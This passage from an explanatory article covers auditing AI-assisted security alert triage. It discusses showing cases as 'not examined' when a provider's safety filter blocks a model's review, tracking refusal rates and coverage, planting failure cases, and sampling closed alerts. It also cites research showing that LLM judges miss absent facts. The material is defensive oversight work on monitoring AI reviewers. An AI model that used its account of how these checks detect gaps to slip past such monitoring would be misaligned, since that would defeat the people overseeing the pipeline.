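When an unanswered case reaches a person, the screen should show "not examined" where the findings would normally appear. For the blocked script, the full message could be: "Not examined. The AI provider's safety filter stopped this review before it produced a verdict. Nobody has checked this script." If the cause is unknown, the message can include that instead. When a model has reviewed nine of ten files, the tenth should appear above the findings on the other nine, and the person should decide separately what to do about it.

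A clear message may not be enough, since clinicians missed more needed treatments after a deferral message even though they had just passed a test of whether they understood it. The screen could therefore ask reviewers to answer "yes", "no" or "can't tell" to each open question, such as whether the script runs another program, whether the team recognises the address the script contacts and whether the script ran before anyone stopped it. The software would keep the case open until they had answered every question, and would send it to a more experienced analyst if any answer was "can't tell".

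This design is untested on people, but a similar change helped AI systems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could detect errors in medical notes by comparing them with transcripts of the consultations. The study used pairs of notes that differed by one error and measured how often a model rated the flawed note lower; guessing would give 0.5. Eight versions of the model judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was added or altered information, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when a fact was missing.

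Rewording the instructions and taking a vote among several answers didn't solve the problem. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped, but the more sensitive of the two methods built this way still detected only 36.9% of the flawed notes and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound ones.

The result suggests "Does this script run another program?" might work better than "Is anything wrong?", because it gives the reviewer something specific to look for. People may benefit less than models. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians caught missing information about as often as other errors. A fixed list of questions could also distract a reviewer from a danger it doesn't cover, so the form needs space for other findings.

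The questions also take time. Suppose they raise the share of attacks that reviewers catch from 76% to 90% but make each review 50% longer. With a 6% chance of a real attack, the extra time is worthwhile only if preventing one miss is worth more than the time spent on about 60 ordinary reviews. That is probably true for a company's main servers but may not be for a test machine.

Fox and colleagues' results are also a reason not to rely on a second model to notice an incomplete review. If a case has ten files, ordinary software can compare the list of files with the list of verdicts and report any file that has no verdict.

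### Checks on the process

Cisco Talos recommends that security teams start by measuring their refusal rate. They should divide refusals by the number of cases that arrived, because a case lost before reaching the model produces no reply. Each day, the cases that the system flagged, cleared and left unexamined should add up to the number that arrived.

Teams should track refusals and coverage for each type of case. Suppose a team receives 2,500 alerts a week, 100 of which contain scripts, and its model normally refuses 5% of each type. If script refusals rise from 5 to 12 a week, total refusals rise from about 125 to 132, which is well within normal variation. But chance alone would produce 12 or more script refusals less than once in 100 weeks. The team could then check whether the provider had changed a filter or an attacker had changed tactics.

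A team can test whether the procedure works when something breaks by planting cases, such as a file that its provider is known to block, a file that exceeds the length limit, and an ordinary alert submitted while a tool is disconnected. Each should reach a person as "not examined". If none of 60 planted failures is closed by mistake, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such failures would be. The team can also plant attacks to measure how many real problems the reviewers catch, which gives the value of e for the cost rule.

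Good test cases are hard to make. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a medical note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Often the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A security team should likewise confirm that a planted attack contains the intended evidence and that reviewers can't recognise it as a test.

Planted cases cover only failures somebody has thought of, so a team also needs to check a random sample of closed cases. Lawyers who use software to sort documents for a lawsuit call this an elusion test. They read a random sample of the documents the software set aside as irrelevant and count how many are relevant.

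The share of closed alerts that are harmless can be misleadingly high. In Tsegai and colleagues' main test, 99.3% of the alerts AIDA closed were harmless, and it missed 3% of the attacks. If the software in the invented month closes every unanswered alert, it closes 9,504 alerts, including 34 real attacks. About 99.6% of its closed alerts are harmless, slightly better than AIDA's figure, but it has missed a third of the attacks. A team therefore has to use the rate to estimate how many attacks were missed and compare that with the number it caught.

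The sample also has to be large enough. If a share d of closed cases are real problems, a team needs to examine about 3/d cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Here d is 0.36%, so the team would need to examine about 840. If the pipeline had recorded which alerts never received a verdict, the team could sample from only those 500. Because 6% of them are real, it would need to examine about 50.

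A team can find no attacks in a small sample of closed alerts and still have missed many. If it checked 300 of the 9,504 closed alerts and found no attacks, as many as 1% of all the closed alerts could still be attacks. That would mean 95 missed attacks and 66 caught, a sensitivity of 41%. Auditors should also work without seeing the original decision, or they may repeat the first reviewer's mistake.

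A busy team will be tempted to drop these audits whenever the queue grows. Lykouris and Weng's learning algorithm addresses a similar conflict, because reviewing the posts that look most harmful today can leave too little information about the rest. It prioritizes some posts whose labels would improve later decisions, but keeps at most one of them in the queue at a time. A security team could likewise reserve a few reviews a day for randomly chosen closed alerts, even during a backlog.
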